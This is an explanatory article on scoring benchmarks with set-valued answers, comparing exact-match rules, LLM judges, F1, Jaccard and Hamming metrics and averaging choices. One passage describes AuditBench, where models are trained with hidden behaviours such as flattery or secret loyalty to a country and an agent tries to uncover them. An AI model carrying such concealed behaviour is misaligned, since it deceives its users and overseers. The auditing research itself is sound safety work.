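# Grading Set-Valued Answers: Exact-Match Rules, LLM Judges and How to Validate Them

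## Benchmarks whose answers are sets, and how they are graded

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks with a procedure for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure the abilities of language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each question has a reference answer, which a grader compares with the model's answer. The grader may be a person, a short program or another language model.

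Often the reference answer is a single fact, such as the capital of Bhutan. Other questions have a set-valued answer, which is a collection of items, such as countries, errors or changed rules, in which order and repeats do not matter. The items that the benchmark's authors recorded as correct form the reference set, or ground truth. Sets are harder to grade than single facts because an answer can be partly right. A model may find some of the items, miss others and add a few that do not belong.

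### Where set-valued answers occur

List questions are the most familiar case. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) contains 9,045 questions taken from Wikipedia tables, each with three to ten items in its answer. One question is which Bruno Mars songs were nominated for a choreography award with Mars as both performer and choreographer (there are three). *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 harder questions for agents (language models that work over several steps and can use tools such as web search). A typical task is to list every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%.

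In a second kind of task, the model looks for errors that someone has inserted into a document. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, partly by altering sentences and partly by deleting them. The best system found 71 of the 100 errors and the worst found 30. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) explains that researchers plant errors because real papers come without a ground truth, meaning a complete list of their errors.

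The third kind concerns changes to a system or a model. In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), an agent makes decisions in a simulated setting, such as production scheduling, where a hidden rule determines which action is best. Partway through, the rule changes without notice. Another input replaces one of the relevant ones, and a third starts to have the opposite effect. The agent reports which inputs matter, and in which direction, before and after the change. The difference between the two reports is its account of what changed. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and had an investigating agent work out what the behaviour was.

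### A worked example: ten rules, three changes

Suppose a library runs its lending on a system with ten numbered rules, and an engineer changes three of them:

- Rule 2: the loan period falls from 21 days to 14.
- Rule 5: fines start three days after the due date, where they used to start at once.
- Rule 9: a reader can no longer renew a book that someone else has reserved.

The other seven rules stay the same. A model can try out the system before and after the changes. It must name every changed rule and explain each change.

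The reference set is {2, 5, 9}, and each item has a short reference explanation. A model may overlook rule 2, or it may name rule 2 but wrongly claim that loans now last longer. A few lines of code can check the rule number. The explanation is harder to check because "books are due back after two weeks" and "the loan period falls from 21 days to 14" describe the same new rule but share hardly any words.

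### From answer to score

Grading takes four steps. For example, a model might answer the library question with a paragraph that names rules 2, 5 and 7 and correctly explains the first two.

The grader first extracts the items, here three rule numbers with an explanation each. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026), a benchmark with many list questions, splits answers at commas, semicolons and line breaks, then strips the list markers and drops duplicates. That suits lists of names, but it would split an explanation at its first comma. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran use a pattern that recognises list formatting, so a model can lose points at this step for giving correct facts in the wrong format. They accept this because they want their main score to reflect formatting as well as knowledge. They split the list before grading because they found that a language model grading the whole list at once agreed poorly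 with human graders.

The comparison rule comes next. It decides whether a submitted item and a reference item are the same. It may be a program that compares strings, or an LLM judge, a large language model that reads an answer and a reference and returns a verdict in a single call. Some newer graders are agents, which can open files or run code before they decide. When the items are free text, the grader must also decide which submitted item to compare with which reference item. *ListQA* pairs them by word overlap and sends each pair to the judge. *KnowledgeBerg* applies fixed rules first and uses the judge only for what remains. It lets each reference item match at most once, so repeating an item in different words doesn't raise the score. In the library example, this step yields two matches and leaves rules 7 and 9 unmatched.

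The aggregation rule then turns these verdicts into one score for the answer. Exact set match gives 1 if the submitted set equals the reference set and 0 otherwise, so this answer scores 0. A partial-credit rule gives a partly right answer a score between 0 and 1. The simplest such rule would give this answer two thirds, for two of the three changed rules.

The last step is to average over questions. Gupta and colleagues score each question separately and take the mean, which gives every question equal weight regardless of how long its list is. Pooling the items from all questions into a single score gives longer lists more weight. Wang and colleagues pool for one of their measures, but every reference set for that measure has exactly three members, so the choice makes little difference.

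### Two choices under one name

Grading a set-valued answer requires a rule for comparing items and a rule for combining the verdicts. People often describe the choice as "exact match or LLM judge", which doesn't separate the two. "Exact match" can mean that two strings are identical, which is a comparison rule, or that two sets are identical, which is an aggregation rule. "LLM judge" specifies only how items are compared. Raschka, a machine-learning author, gives the usual advice to use exact match when the right answer has one canonical form, such as a label, and a judge when correct answers vary in wording. That advice is sound for single answers, where there is only one verdict.

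Two answers to the library question, reduced to the rule names, show the difference. Answer A, "rule 2, the fifth rule, rule 9", is completely correct but words one item unusually. Answer B, "rule 2, rule 5", misses rule 9. The string rule recognises only "rule" followed by a numeral, and we assume the judge makes no mistakes. Partial credit here means F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of submitted items that are correct) and recall (the share of reference items that the model found).

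| Comparison rule | All-or-nothing (exact set match) | Partial credit (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| String rule | A scores 0, since "the fifth rule" matches nothing. B scores 0, since rule 9 is absent. | A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.80. |
| LLM judge | A scores 1. B scores 0. | A scores 1 and B scores 0.80. |

Each cell gives a different pair of scores. With a string rule and partial credit, the incomplete answer even beats the complete one.

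Benchmarks compare answers by fixed rule or with a language model judge, and score them all-or-nothing or by F1. All four combinations are in use. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), an agent must work out which objects activate a device and what type of rule governs them. A fixed rule gives it credit only if both the type and the exact set of objects are right. Wang and colleagues also compare by fixed rule, down to the direction of each input, but score the changes by F1. Gupta and colleagues use a language model to match the items and report both an all-or-nothing score, "Fully Correct", and F1. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran combine a judge with F1.

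The string row includes more than literal comparison. A program can ignore capital letters or allow a numerical tolerance. It can also compare fields regardless of their order, which Raschka recommends for structured data. Wang and colleagues avoid most wording problems by having agents report inputs and directions in a structured form, but this means they never see a free-form explanation.

When an item has parts, their grades must also be combined into a grade for the item. *UltraHorizon* (2025), a benchmark in which agents discover the hidden rules of simulated environments, does this differently across environments. One judge prompt allots 20 points to each of five rules. Another allows a verdict of "Correct" only if the agent identifies both the condition that triggers a rule and its outcome. Anyone grading the library example has to decide whether a model that names rule 2 but explains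 it wrongly earns half the item or none of it.

Both choices affect real scores. In *DeepSearchQA*, where the comparison rule stays fixed, the top agent got 66.09% of its answers fully correct and had an F1 of 81.90, a gap much too large to be chance. The two metrics also ranked some models differently. GPT-5 with high reasoning led Gemini 3 Pro Preview on fully correct answers, 59.41% to 56.56%, but trailed it on F1, 73.24 to 76.86. GPT-5's lead on fully correct answers is small enough to be chance, so this reversal is suggestive at most.

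Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, varied the comparison rule instead. Twelve models answered 406 questions on Indian financial regulation, and Pall scored the same outputs by strict string matching and by an LLM judge. Strict matching can mark "19,000 crore" wrong when the reference is "Rs. 19,000 crore". Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first by string matching and Gemini 2.5 Pro by the judge, and the rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.273. With only twelve models, that correlation is indistinguishable from zero, so the rankings look unrelated rather than opposed. The judge's scores also lie within eight points of one another, so small changes in score can easily change the ranking. Each question has one answer rather than a list, so the aggregation rule cannot have contributed to the disagreement.

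### Mistakes by the model and mistakes by the grader

A model's answer can omit items that are in the reference set (missing items), include items that are not (extra items), or do both. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, an agent lists New Hampshire and Vermont as the states bordering Maine, but only New Hampshire does. When Wang and colleagues asked eight models which inputs mattered after the hidden rule had changed, 44.8% of the reports both left out relevant inputs and added irrelevant ones. Another 30.0% only left inputs out, 17.9% only added irrelevant ones, and 7.3% were exactly right.

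A grader makes a false accept when it passes a wrong item or answer, and a false reject when it fails a right one. If a model writes that under the new rule 9 "readers can no longer renew books", a judge that passes this makes a false accept, because the change affects only reserved books. The string rule's rejection of "the fifth rule" was a false reject. The final score doesn't distinguish a grader's mistakes from a model's. A falsely rejected item counts as an extra, and the reference item it should have matched counts as missing, so a single false reject lowers both precision and recall.

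Extra items are hard to grade when the reference set is known to be incomplete. In Litvak's study, the system that commented most wrote 704 comments on the ten papers and caught 66 planted errors. Some of the remaining comments were presumably false alarms, but others may have identified real flaws already in the papers. Litvak therefore measured only recall, not precision. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) has each system review a clean copy of every paper as well as three copies with inserted errors. Comments on the clean copy cannot refer to inserted errors, so they are counted as likely false alarms, though some may identify real flaws in the original paper.

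### What people do with the scores

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, points out that people use benchmark scores to decide whether to deploy a model, to rank laboratories or to certify a system as safe, and that in doing so they treat the score as a measure of some hidden property of the model. The score also depends on the grading rule, and standards for grading are still new. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sought comments on draft guidance until the end of March 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

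*AuditBench*, a safety benchmark, tests which tools help an investigator uncover a model's hidden behaviour. After each investigation, the investigating agent submits ten guesses, and a language model judges whether any of them captures the true behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58.0% with the best tool. A run counts as a success even if the other nine guesses are wrong. Under this grading, a model that listed all ten of the library's rules would get full marks for each one that had changed. This may be reasonable for an auditor who can follow up ten leads, but the 58.0% measures only whether the true behaviour was somewhere on the list, and the judge has ten chances per run to accept a guess that is merely close.

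## All-or-nothing scoring and partial credit

After a grader decides which submitted items match the reference set, a formula turns those verdicts into a score. The choice of formula determines how much credit a nearly complete answer gets, and it can change which answer a model should give. We assume for now that every verdict is correct.

### The formulas

Let S be the set of items a model submits and G the reference set. |S| is the number of items in S, S ∩ G contains the items in both sets, and S ∪ G contains the items in at least one. N is the number of candidates the model could have named, which is ten in the library example.

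- **Exact set match** (also called subset accuracy): 1 if S = G, otherwise 0.
- **Precision** (P): |S ∩ G| / |S|.
- **Recall** (R): |S ∩ G| / |G|.
- **F1**: 2PR / (P + R), which simplifies to 2|S ∩ G| / (|S| + |G|).
- **Jaccard index**: |S ∩ G| / |S ∪ G|.
- **Hamming accuracy**: 1 − (missing items + extra items) / N. This is the share of candidates that the model classified correctly, counting those it rightly left out.

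In the library example the changed rules are 2, 5 and 9. The table scores three ordinary answers and two extreme ones.

| Answer | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard | Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {2, 5} | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| {2, 5, 7, 9} | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| {1, 3} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| All ten rules | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
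| No rules | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

Exact match gives the same score to an answer with one mistake and an answer with nothing right. F1 and Jaccard always rank two answers to the same question the same way, because F1 = 2J / (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard index. Their averages over many questions can still rank two models differently, because F1 gives more credit to partly correct answers.

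Hamming accuracy can give a high score to a model that misses every change. Most rules stay the same, so a model that reports no changes scores 0.70, and it would score 0.97 if three rules in a hundred changed. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *ScratchWorld*, found the same problem when they tested whether language models can predict what a program will do. They used projects in Scratch, a programming language built from visual blocks, and ran them to get the correct answers. On items that span many steps, predicting no change gets 91.4% of the fields in the program's state right.

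The main score is therefore an F1 over changed fields, where a field counts only if the model also gives its correct new value. A guess that nothing changes scores 0 on one-step items where something does change. On simple test programs, seven leading language models scored at most 30.0% when they saw only the state and at most 55.4% when they could also read the program. In the library example, the equivalent scoring would give credit for rule 2 only if the model also said that loans now last 14 days.

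### How strictness grows with the size of the set

Suppose a model finds each of the k changed rules with probability r and wrongly adds each of the N − k unchanged rules with probability q. Suppose also that these N outcomes are independent. For an exact match the model must find every changed rule, which has probability r^k, and leave out every unchanged one, which has probability (1 − q)^(N − k). Multiplying the two gives

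P(exact match) = r^k (1 − q)^(N − k).

With N = 10, k = 3, r = 0.9 and q = 0.05, the first factor is 0.73 and the second 0.70, so the chance of an exact match is about 0.51. This model classifies 93.5% of individual rules correctly but gets the whole list right only about half the time. The seven unchanged rules lower the chance of an exact match slightly more than the three changed ones do, even though the model is more reliable on each unchanged rule.

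With 20 rules, six changes and the same r and q, the chance of an exact match falls to 0.26. With 100 rules and 30 changes, it is about one in a thousand. When errors are rare, this chance is close to e^(−m), where m is the expected number of mistakes per answer. In the ten-rule case, m is 0.65 and the approximation gives 0.52. A longer list therefore lowers the score even if the model is just as reliable on each item.

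All-or-nothing scoring makes questions with many wrong candidates especially hard to get right. If a question asks for countries and 190 of them do not qualify, a model with an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly including each one will avoid all of them only 39% of the time.

#### When mistakes come together

Mistakes are rarely independent. A model that misunderstands how to query the library system will probably get several rules wrong at once. If mistakes cluster in a few answers, more answers are perfect than if the same number of mistakes were spread out.

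With the error rates above (10% on each changed rule and 5% on each unchanged one), exact match can range from 0.35 to 0.90, while Hamming accuracy stays at 0.935. Exact match is 0.35 if no answer contains more than one mistake, because 65% of answers then contain exactly one. It is 0.90 if mistakes coincide as much as possible.

The lower limit follows from an inequality in *Multi-label classification* (2020). The proportion of answers with at least one wrong label is at most c times the proportion of labels that are wrong, where c is the number of labels. Here the bound is 10 × 0.065 = 0.65. The paper uses the inequality to prove that training a classifier to get few labels wrong also limits how often its answers contain an error. This guarantee weakens as c grows.

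*Beyond Factual Accuracy* (Kim and Kim, 2026) provides data for checking dependence. Models were asked to explain something from a single perspective, such as the fall of Rome from an economic perspective. Each reference item is a chain of reasoning with one or more links, and the judge counts a chain as present only if the response reproduces every link. For three models given the relevant facts, average recall was 34.4 points lower on three-link questions than on one-link questions. When Kim and Kim gave each chain credit for the share of its links that were present, the drop was 13.6 points, so much of the apparent trouble with long chains came from requiring every link.

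If links succeed or fail independently, the share of three-link chains that a model fully reproduces should be roughly the cube of the share of links it reproduces. The figures below are calculated from the recall and drops that Kim and Kim report.

| Model | Links reproduced | Whole chains expected if independent | Whole chains observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.7% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 55.3% | 62.5% |
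| Gemma3-27B | 75.5% | 43.0% | 56.5% |

Assuming that links succeed or fail independently predicts almost exactly how many whole chains GPT-5 reproduces. The other two models reproduce more whole chains than this assumption predicts, so their links tend to succeed or fail together. Some questions may be easier than others, which would have the same effect.

Precision stayed between 43% and 54% with or without partial credit, because the models kept adding explanations from perspectives that nobody had asked for. The low precision therefore reflects a real weakness in the models, whereas much of the drop in recall came from all-or-nothing scoring.

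#### Floor effects and sudden gains

A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that most scores sit near zero and no longer separate good models from bad ones. Suppose two models each wrongly add 20% of the unchanged library rules, but one finds 30% of the changed rules and the other finds 50%. Their chances of an exact match are 0.6% and 2.6%. On 100 such questions, the weaker model would average fewer than one exact match and the stronger model two or three, so luck could easily hide the difference. Their recall, measured over 300 changed rules, would separate them clearly.

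In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo applied the same arithmetic to "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, they argued that many of these jumps came from the metric. If a model's accuracy on each part of an answer improves steadily, its chance of getting every part right stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. For a list of ten items with no false additions, raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 takes exact match from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%.

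Jason Wei, who had helped to introduce the idea of emergent abilities, replied that for many tasks only the exact answer is useful. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, so there is little point in giving credit for 37. An all-or-nothing metric can make steady progress look like a sudden jump, but *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tasks performance stays at chance until a model's training loss falls below a threshold, even with continuous metrics.

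### The metric changes the best answer

Suppose exactly two of three rules, A, B and C, have changed, and a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to {A, B}, 0.3 to {A, C} and 0.4 to {B, C}. The table shows the expected score of two possible answers.

| Answer | Exact match | Hamming accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {B, C} | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| {A, B, C} | 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Under exact match, the best answer is {B, C}, the most likely set. Under Hamming accuracy and F1, the best answer is {A, B, C}, even though it must be wrong because only two rules changed. Rules A, B and C are each more likely than not to have changed, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, so including each one raises the expected Hamming accuracy. The three-rule answer has an F1 of 0.80 whichever set is true, because it always contains both changed rules and one extra.

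This result is well known in research on multi-label classification, where a program assigns a set of labels to an object, such as topics to a news article. Researchers usually work with losses, which are one minus the score. The loss for exact match is called subset 0/1 loss, and the loss for Hamming accuracy is called Hamming loss. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020) gives the best prediction for each. Including every label with a probability above one half minimises Hamming loss, whether or not the labels depend on one another. Choosing the most probable whole set minimises subset 0/1 loss, but it requires knowing how the labels depend on one another.

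*On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013) calculates the most F1 a classifier can lose by choosing the answer that is best for exact match, and finds that the drop can be large. In the three-rule example it is only 0.10. *A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (2020) treats Hamming loss and subset 0/1 loss as two ways of extending the ordinary right-or-wrong score to sets, and proposes a wider class of losses meant to overcome the drawbacks of both.

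F1 also rewards guessing when an item is likely enough to be correct. Suppose an answer has an F1 of F, and one more item would be correct with probability p. Adding the item increases the expected numerator of 2|S ∩ G| / (|S| + |G|) by 2p and the denominator by 1. For a reference set of known size, this raises the expected score whenever p is greater than F/2. An answer with an F1 of 0.8 gains from any item that is more than 40% likely to be correct, but the threshold falls to 20% for an answer with an F1 of 0.4, so F1 rewards weaker models more for padding their lists.

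It therefore matters whether a prompt tells the model how its answer will be scored. *INS-ActBench* (Chen, Lin and Xu, 2026), a benchmark built from actuarial exams, does this. Its 1,149 case questions ask for every correct option on a list, and the prompt states that any missing or extra option means zero credit. A model that follows this instruction should submit the complete set that is most likely to be correct, including options it would leave out if only wrong choices were penalized.

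### Benchmarks scored both ways

Chen and colleagues also rescored the case questions, giving half credit to answers that included only some of the correct options. Every model's score rose, but by very different amounts, and a different model ranked first.

| Model | Exact match | With half credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.3% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.5% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 44.6% | 62.1% |
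| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.9% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.3% | 57.5% |

GPT-5.5's lead under exact match is small enough to be due to chance, but Gemini's lead under half credit is probably too large for that. Chen and colleagues conclude that models more often miss correct options than choose wrong ones. This fits Gemini's results but not GPT-5.5's, assuming that half credit went only to answers without a wrong option. On that assumption, GPT-5.5's eight-point gain under half credit means that 16% of its answers were incomplete but otherwise right. Another 27.7% contained a wrong option or were empty. For Gemini, the shares are 28% and 16.5%.

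The half-credit scores also don't show what the models would have scored if they had been given the half-credit rule in advance. The rule gives the same credit for two correct options out of six as for five out of six, so a model could get half credit on nearly every question by choosing only the two options it was most confident in.

Strict scoring may also contribute to the benchmark's main finding, that models do much worse on cases than on knowledge questions. GPT-5.5 scored 93.3% on the knowledge questions, which have one correct option each, and 56.3% on the cases, where it had to find every correct option. But five people with actuarial training scored 84.4% and 79.6% on samples of the same two parts, under the same rules, so the rule alone doesn't explain the size of the models' drop.

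#### DeepSearchQA

Gupta and colleagues sort every answer to their 900 web-research prompts into one of four categories:

- **Fully correct:** the submitted set equals the reference set.
- **Fully incorrect:** it contains no correct item.
- **Partially correct:** it contains some of the correct items but not all, with or without extras.
- **Correct with extraneous answers:** it contains every correct item and at least one wrong one.

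The categories explain why the leader's F1 in the January 2026 results above was so much higher than its share of fully correct answers, and why GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview swapped ranks. The partially correct share in the table is 100% minus the other three shares.

| Model | Fully correct | Extra items | Partially correct | Fully incorrect | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 10.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% | 81.9 |
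| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.4% | 6.6% | 14.1% | 19.9% | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6% | 9.9% | 20.8% | 12.8% | 76.9 |

A fully correct answer has an F1 of 1 and a fully incorrect one 0, so the rest of each model's F1 comes from the two middle categories. Answers in those categories average an F1 of about two thirds for all three models, so GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well when they were partly right. Gemini was partly right more often (31% of answers against 21%) and completely wrong less often. Whether that makes it the better model depends on what a user can do with an incomplete list.

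Scores have risen a good deal since January. Among sites that collect model scores, LLM Stats listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.931 in June 2026, and LLM Reference lists an F1 of 95.0 for Kimi K3 as of July 16. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, compared search tools on the benchmark. Its best result as of August 14 was 77.0% accuracy, from Claude Opus 5 with up to 25 rounds of search. That figure counts complete lists, so it is comparable to the 66.09% from January. The gap between it and Kimi K3's 95.0 is weak evidence about which model is better, since the leader's F1 in January was 16 points above its share of complete lists.

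#### Partial matches that did not count

*IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand that sharing one person's data can expose other people. One question asks the model to list everyone else affected, such as the other people in a group photo. A language model judge records whether each list is correct and whether it is a partial match, but the main results count partial matches as wrong.

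On this question, partial matches made up 16% to 36% of the answers, depending on the model and the judge. They may explain why Qwen2.5-14B got 73–74% of the lists right and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B only 61–64%. About a third of the larger model's lists were partial matches, compared with less than a fifth of the smaller one's. If no list counted as both correct and partial, the larger model was completely wrong only a few percent of the time and the smaller one about 9% of the time. The larger model found at least one of the right people more often, but made more lists with something missing or added.

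A "partial match" can be a list with missing people, extra people or both, so readers cannot tell from the published figures which mistake the larger model made.

Hussain and colleagues also found that accuracy did not fall as the number of other people rose from one to five. But they averaged accuracy over nine questions, most of which do not ask for the full list, and only eight of the 97 scenarios involve five other people. The result therefore does not show whether longer lists are harder to get exactly right, as the formula for exact match implies.

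### Averaging over questions, and the empty set

Macro averaging takes the mean of the question scores, while micro averaging pools the items from all questions and computes one score. Suppose a model finds all three changes in one system and 12 of 30 in another, with no extras. Its F1 scores are 1 and 0.57, so macro F1 is 0.79. The pooled counts are 15 correct items, 15 submitted and 33 in the reference sets. These give a micro F1 of 0.63, which is closer to the score on the long list because that list contains 30 of the 33 reference items.

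Macro F1 can also be computed in two ways, by averaging each answer's F1 or by computing F1 from the average precision and recall. Suppose one answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, and another has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1. Each has an F1 of 0.33, so the first method gives 0.33. Precision and recall both average 0.6, so the second method gives 0.6. If a report gives only "average F1", readers can't tell which method was used.

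The same issue arises when a benchmark has parts of different sizes. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, 9,749 of the 12,050 questions are in the knowledge section. When they weight the three sections equally, GPT-5.5 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 72.94 to 72.66, and the human participants score 82.97, higher than every model. When they weight every question equally, Gemini leads GPT-5.5 by 88.27 to 87.44, and three models score above 82.97.

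One of those three results depends on an uneven comparison. The human participants answered 100 questions from each section, so their 82.97 still weights the sections equally. Reweighted like the models' scores, it would be about 84.0, which is still below GPT-5.5 and Gemini but above DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 83.63.

Some benchmarks also mix metrics. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model performance, describes one that scores each task by precision, recall, F1 or as right or wrong, depending on the type of task. A list with half the correct items and no wrong ones earns 1 on a precision task, 0.5 on a recall task and 0 on a right-or-wrong task, so a model's average depends partly on how many tasks of each type the benchmark includes.

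Empty sets need a special case. If the engineer changed nothing and the model correctly reports no changes, precision, recall and F1 are all 0/0. The sensible convention is to score this answer 1, but scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, returns 0 with a warning unless the user changes the setting. If the reference set is empty and the model names even one rule, F1 is 0, so these questions are all-or-nothing even under F1.

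Leaving out questions whose correct answer is an empty set is simpler, but a benchmark in which something has always changed cannot detect a model that invents changes. Including them exposes gaps in the scoring definitions. In DeepSearchQA's scheme, a correct report that nothing qualifies would be both fully correct, because the sets are equal, and fully incorrect, because they share no item.

### When to be strict

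The main argument for strict scoring is that partial credit can reward hedging, or listing doubtful items in case they are right. Recall alone gives full marks to a model that names all ten rules. F1 lowers that score to 0.46, but a model that names one changed rule and nothing else scores only slightly higher, at 0.50.

F1 penalises a single extra item only slightly, although Gupta and colleagues describe it as strictly penalising long lists of guesses. One of their examples of hedging is an agent that lists Pluto among the planets. If the agent also lists all eight actual planets, it scores 0 under exact match but 0.94 under F1, even though it has failed to settle the one doubtful case.

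A benchmark can discourage hedging without giving up partial credit. It can limit the number of items a model may submit, or subtract a fixed amount for each wrong one. It can also report precision separately, so readers can see when a model has gained recall by guessing.

Another argument for all-or-nothing scoring is that in some tasks one omission spoils the result. If a librarian rewrites the staff manual from a list of changes that leaves out rule 9, the manual is wrong even if the rest is accurate. The share of complete lists then measures how often the librarian can use the model's output without checking it, while an F1 of 0.82 has no such simple meaning.

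Missing and extra items seldom do equal harm, yet exact match treats them alike. The librarian can check an extra rule in a minute but may never notice a missing one. A weighted version of F1 can account for this difference: F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R), where a β above 1 gives more weight to recall. With β = 2, the answer {2, 5}, which misses one of the three correct items, scores 0.71, and {2, 5, 7, 9}, which has all three and one extra, scores 0.94. Their ordinary F1 scores are only 0.06 apart. The right β depends on how much worse a missing item is than an extra one, and benchmark designers can't decide that for every user.

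Exact-match scores also help distinguish very good models. A model that finds 98% of items and one that finds 99% have nearly the same recall. But if every list has ten items, misses are independent and neither model adds wrong items, their exact-match scores are 82% and 90%. As F1 scores on DeepSearchQA pass 90, exact match leaves more room to tell the best models apart. It is less useful for comparing weak models, because their scores cluster near zero (the floor effect).

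The same sensitivity makes strict scores unreliable when the grader makes mistakes. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 3% of correct items, independently. A perfect ten-item answer then gets an average recall of 0.97 but passes as an exact match only 74% of the time. A string mismatch or a wrong item in the reference set can also make a correct answer fail.

Strict scoring also hides why an answer failed. A model that stops searching too early and one that adds too many items both score 0, though they need different fixes. Reporting result categories, as DeepSearchQA does, solves much of this problem without extra grading. Publishing the verdict on every item is more useful still, because readers can compute whichever score fits their use.

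## Deciding whether two listed items are the same

Exact match and F1 both depend on a rule for deciding whether two items match. A strict rule rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, and a loose one accepts wrong answers that look similar to correct ones. With lists, the grader must also work out which items to compare.

The table runs roughly from the strictest rule to the loosest and gives a typical mistake in each direction.

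| Comparison rule | Correct answer it may reject | Wrong answer it may accept | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw string equality | "Rule 2" for "rule 2" | Georgia the US state for Georgia the country | Almost nothing |
| Normalised strings | "the second rule" for "rule 2" | "10²" for "102" | Almost nothing |
| Closed option list | One that the list leaves out | A lucky guess | Writing the options, and an easier question |
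| Numeric tolerance | "two weeks" for "14 days" | 1950 for 2000, at 5% | Choosing the tolerance |
| Running the answer | One that the test system cannot run | One that fails only on untested cases | Building the test system |
| Small trained matcher | One unlike its training data | A wrong answer close to the reference | Labelled data and training |
| LLM verdict | One with true details that the reference lacks | A plausible near miss | A model call per comparison |

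### Strings, option lists and numbers

Raw string equality almost never accepts a wrong item, but it can reject many correct ones. Epstein (2026) encountered this problem in *AusClinBench* with 142 questions on Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises. Epstein put each question to the models twice, once alone and once with the text of the relevant rule. If a model was wrong both times, this counted as a "reasoning failure", because the model answered wrongly even when given the rule.

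In an early version with 25 models, 168 of 3,042 model-question pairs were reasoning failures. Epstein read the questions behind most of them and found that models had often given the right answer but worded it differently. They wrote "the entire limb" where the answer key had "entire_limb", and "only if clinically necessary" where it had "clinically necessary". Some lost credit for typing a range with a dash instead of a hyphen. Such answers fail with or without the rule, so string mismatches were counted as reasoning failures.

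Normalisation removes superficial differences before the comparison. *KnowledgeBerg* converts variant characters to a standard form, collapses spaces, lowercases the text and strips final punctuation. These steps can also erase real differences, as when character conversion turns "10²" into "102" or lowercasing turns "US" into "us". Epstein tried a normaliser that ignored case, underscores, types of dash and leading articles. On nine questions with free-text keys, it recovered only 25 of 107 reasoning failures, because most of the others were paraphrases.

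A looser string test checks only whether the reference appears in the answer. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran use one for a secondary score. It accepts answers with extra words, but it would also accept "rule 10" when the reference is "rule 1".

#### What option lists change

To fix this, Epstein gave the nine questions a closed list of options and reran every model on them, still grading by exact match. Reasoning failures on those questions fell from 107 to 16, bringing the total down from 168 to 77. Every model's score without the rule text rose by 0.3 to 4.8 points.

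Some of that gain comes from recognising an answer in a list being easier than producing it. Epstein could not separate the two effects. On one question, the share of models answering correctly without the rule text rose from 0% to 96%, which fits either explanation. But the lists did not always reveal the answer. On another converted question, all 28 models in the later version were still wrong without the rule text, and their answers were spread across all four wrong options.

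The options also raised the chance of guessing correctly on the converted fields from zero to between 1.3% and 25%. Epstein therefore also reports an adjusted score, (correct − chance) / (1 − chance), which is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect result. To make guessing harder, Epstein took wrong options from the models' own earlier answers or from real alternatives in the same rule, and put the options in alphabetical order because Epstein had usually written the correct one first.

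How much guessing helps on list questions depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose a model knows that three of the ten library rules changed, but not which three. If it picks three at random, it will be exactly right once in 120 tries on average, but its average F1 will be 0.30.

Another 24 questions in *AusClinBench* still have free-text fields. Epstein's normaliser would change 20 of the 458 answers marked wrong on these questions to correct, and he concludes that little of the wording problem remains. But the normaliser caught only about a quarter of the failures on the nine converted questions, so 20 is better treated as a minimum.

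#### Numbers

Numbers need a tolerance because two correct calculations can differ slightly. *SLEUTHBENCH* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez et al., 2026) plants statistical patterns in public data tables and asks models to find them. One question asks which column has a "sweet spot" where results are best, and at what value. Any value within 5% of the reference counts as correct. That is reasonable for an estimated peak but would be useless for dates, since 5% of 2000 is a century. The size of a percentage tolerance can also depend on the unit, since 5% of 20°C is one degree but 5% of the same temperature in kelvin is almost 15.

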